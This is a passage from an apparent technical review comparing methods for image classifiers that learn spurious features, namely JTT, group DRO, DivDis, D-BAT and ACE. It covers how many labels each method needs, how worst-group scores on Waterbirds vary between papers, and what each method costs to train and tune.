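DivDis also used 16 target labels to choose a head. Lee and colleagues argue that this is no unfair advantage, because JTT and similar methods already use labelled target data for tuning. The full validation sets have about 1,200 photographs for Waterbirds and 20,000 for CelebA, so JTT's tuning used far more labels than DivDis needed to choose a head. But JTT did just as well on Waterbirds with 119 validation photographs, so the real difference is smaller. DivDis also used more than those 16 labels in this comparison, because Lee and colleagues tuned its settings on labelled target data too.

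To choose between DivDis heads, a person only has to say whether an animal in the desert is a cow or a camel. JTT's group labels must also record the background, so the person has to know beforehand that the background is the problem.

Tuning DivDis on held-out source data would reduce its need for labels further, but Daniels and colleagues doubt that this works under complete correlation.

No published experiment seems to compare upsampling and disagreement losses using the same network, number of labels and hyperparameter search, on source data with several proportions of counterexamples.

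### Scores from different papers

Comparing scores from separate papers is not a reliable substitute for such an experiment. The table shows how much the worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds depends on who measured it. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) presents an ensemble of deliberately varied classifiers.

| Paper | Ordinary training | JTT | DivDis |
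|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | | |
| Liu and colleagues, who developed JTT | 72.6% | 86.7% | |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | |
| Lee and colleagues | | | 85.6% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues, best single network | 76.5% | | 87.2% |
| Daniels and colleagues | 51.1% | | 67.7% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 86.4% | |
| *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles* | 69.1% | | |

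Ordinary training scores range from 51.1% to 85.5%, a wider spread than the gain from JTT or DivDis in any row of the table. JTT's scores vary much less, so its apparent benefit, which ranges from 0.1 to 21.5 points, depends mostly on the baseline. DivDis gained 10.7 points over ordinary training in one paper and 16.6 in another. Scores in the ACE paper are probably low because it trained for only five epochs and tuned without target labels.

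A lead of one or two points among high scores on Waterbirds is also weak evidence that one method is better than another. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained and tested a network on photographs with the background removed, so that it could use only the bird, and it reached 85.6%. JTT and group DRO scored slightly higher in the same experiments, even though their photographs included the background. Liu, Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted their methods too closely to this benchmark.

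No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to run JTT and a disagreement loss on unlabelled target data under the same conditions. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles* comes fairly close, since it compares its varied classifiers with JTT, but half of its main table combines scores from the original papers with results for its own method on a stronger starting network. *DDB* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to balance the training data, lists the same JTT scores that Liu and colleagues reported in 2021, 86.7% and 81.1%.

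Differences between papers are easier to interpret when they are large, as they are on the tumour images of Camelyon17. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, JTT scored about four points lower than ordinary training on this dataset, while in a separate paper D-BAT scored 8.5 or 12.8 points higher, depending on which hospital its unlabelled images came from. Nobody has identified a single spurious feature or a set of counterexamples in these images, so JTT's first network may not have made errors that were useful to upsample.

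### Requirements and costs

The table lists what each method needs. The entries for target labels describe how the researchers obtained their published results.

| Requirement | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled counterexamples | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unlabelled inputs on which the features conflict | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group labels | For tuning | For all training examples and for tuning | No | No | No |
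| Target labels | Validation set for tuning | Validation set for tuning | 16 by default to choose a head, often more for tuning | Validation set to choose a model and the penalty weight | Some to choose a head, none for tuning |
| Mix rate that the loss assumes | None | None | The rate at which the features are independent, 0.5 if they are balanced | 1 | At least the designer's bound |
| Training cost | Two networks, the second on a larger dataset | About one ordinary run | About twice the cost per step | One complete network after another | One shared network, with source and target inputs at each step |

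JTT can take considerably more computation than two ordinary training runs, because the second network sees every misclassified example λ times per epoch. On Waterbirds, about 256 photographs are misclassified and λ is 100, so an epoch covers about 30,000 photographs instead of 4,795. On CelebA, some 14,000 faces are misclassified and λ is 50, so an epoch is about five times as long as usual. Training for fewer epochs can compensate for this.

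Extra heads add very little computation to DivDis. On the four-part collages, going from two heads to four raised the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT requires training another complete network for each additional model. In the image experiments of Daniels and colleagues, each ACE step used 64 target inputs and 32 source inputs, so it processed three times as many inputs as the source batch alone.

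Tuning multiplies the compute needed for training. Lee and colleagues list four values for each of the two DivDis penalty weights on Waterbirds, which makes 16 combinations. A JTT search has to cover λ and the first network's stopping time as well as the usual settings, and each new stopping time produces a new error set, so the second network has to be retrained from scratch.
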